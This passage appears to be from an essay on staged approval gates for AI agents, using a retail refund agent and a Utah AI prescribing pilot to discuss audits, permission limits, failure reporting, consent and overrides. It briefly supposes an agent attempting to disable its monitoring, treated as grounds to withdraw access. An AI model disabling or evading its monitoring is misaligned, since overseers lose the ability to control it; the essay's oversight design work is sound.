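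It should take less evidence from observed behavior to close this gate than to open it. One clear attempt to disable monitoring is enough reason to withdraw an agent's access, but a year without such an attempt is not enough reason to give the agent control over the monitoring. Supervised internal use is still valuable because it reveals faults that tests miss. Anthropic's limited use of a new model during its November delay is an example.

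### Objections from people who have to use the gate

#### It takes too long

The refund gate takes 69 days after the tests, about as long as the recent interval between new Anthropic models, and its audits take about 520 hours. If staff spend five minutes on each payment, an independent agent saves about eight hours a day, or five after subtracting the time spent on continuing audits. The agent must therefore operate fully for about 105 days to save as many hours as the gate's audits took. If the retailer repeated the whole process for every new model, it would lose money.

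The shorter route for updates is the best answer to this, since it needs only about 50 hours of audits and a check of the changed decisions. The retailer could also accept a higher failure rate. Ruling out a rate of one wrong payment in 100 would take 473 proposals in the supervised step instead of 2,370, but an agent with a failure rate close to that limit could cost nearly $130,000 a year. Delay matters more where people are waiting for help, as in a disaster. Angelidis and colleagues reply that an agent declining a request delays the service by minutes, while a confident but wrong map can lead to deaths.

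#### Staff will use agents without permission

If approval takes ten weeks, an employee may connect a personal AI account to the company's systems on the first day. The company would then have neither tests of the agent nor a record of its behavior. A ban is unlikely to prevent this if the agent saves the employee an hour a day.

The company can reduce the temptation by making the lowest step quick to reach. Under the approach Zheng and colleagues describe, a very capable agent can start by giving advice before the company decides whether it may act. The company can also set its payment system to accept instructions only from agents that have passed the gate. Unapproved agents may still read confidential data, so this restriction protects the money better than the customers' privacy.

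#### Managers will widen permissions on schedule

A manager who has promised that an agent will work independently by December 1 will find it hard to fail the agent for making a second wrong payment on November 28. The manager may argue that the mistake was unusual or ask for another week of cases. Agreeing to either would give a bad agent another chance to pass.

The retailer should therefore write down the number of cases and the allowed failures before it starts, and treat the dates as estimates. The person who signs the promotion should not have a bonus that depends on it. Chatrath and colleagues apply a similar rule to their tests. A company that changes its oversight policy after seeing the results has to test the new policy on new cases. These rules won't stop a determined executive from lowering the standard, but they will make the change obvious.

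#### People will stop reporting failures

Automatic demotion gives the agent's team a reason not to report mistakes. The problem is worse under a rule like Weber and Taneja's, because reviewers can help the agent advance by correcting it less, and a clerk who wants fewer requests to approve has a reason to do that.

In the refund gate, the failure count comes from random audits, so leaving a mistake unreported doesn't improve the agent's score. The auditors should report to someone outside the team. The retailer can also investigate mistakes that staff report without counting them toward the demotion limit, unless they reveal a serious danger. It should then compare the reports with the audits. If the retailer estimates from the audits that 30 payments in a quarter were wrong, but staff reported only two, staff are probably missing or not reporting most of the agent's mistakes.

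#### Nobody asked the people exposed

Zhu and Cai point out that people affected by an agent may never have given it any authority. They argue that these people need notice, a way to challenge decisions and a remedy for harm. Weber and Taneja's agent begins by observing professionals at work, which may include confidential conversations with clients. They say that an organization must establish a lawful basis for this observation before it starts.

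Utah's patients at least choose the service and pay for it. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month. A customer who returns a kettle has not chosen to take part in a trial. The retailer could ask for consent, but those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and fraudsters would choose whichever route was easier to exploit. Clear notice and a quick way to reach a person are probably enough for refunds, since the retailer bears the cost of most of the agent's mistakes. They are not enough for AI research that could affect the public, because people can't opt out of its effects. Any consent to that research has to come through laws and public bodies.

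#### Someone will override the gate

Public bodies can disagree about who should decide. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal and state law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA signaled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused the request. Its AI office, which had approved the pilot, also answered the board's objection. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the office stressed that the system could not handle controlled substances. That limit was a real protection, but an office that has approved a project may find it hard to judge fairly whether to stop it.

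For the refund agent, any staff member should be able to stop payments, but only a named senior person outside the product team should be able to restart them. An emergency may justify an exception to the agent's usual limits. Suppose a faulty heater produces 5,000 refund requests in one weekend, far more than the staff can approve. The senior person could let the agent pay refunds on that model for 48 hours, with a higher daily cap and an audit on Monday. The exception should end automatically, and the 5,000 nearly identical payments should count as very little evidence when the retailer next considers raising the limit.
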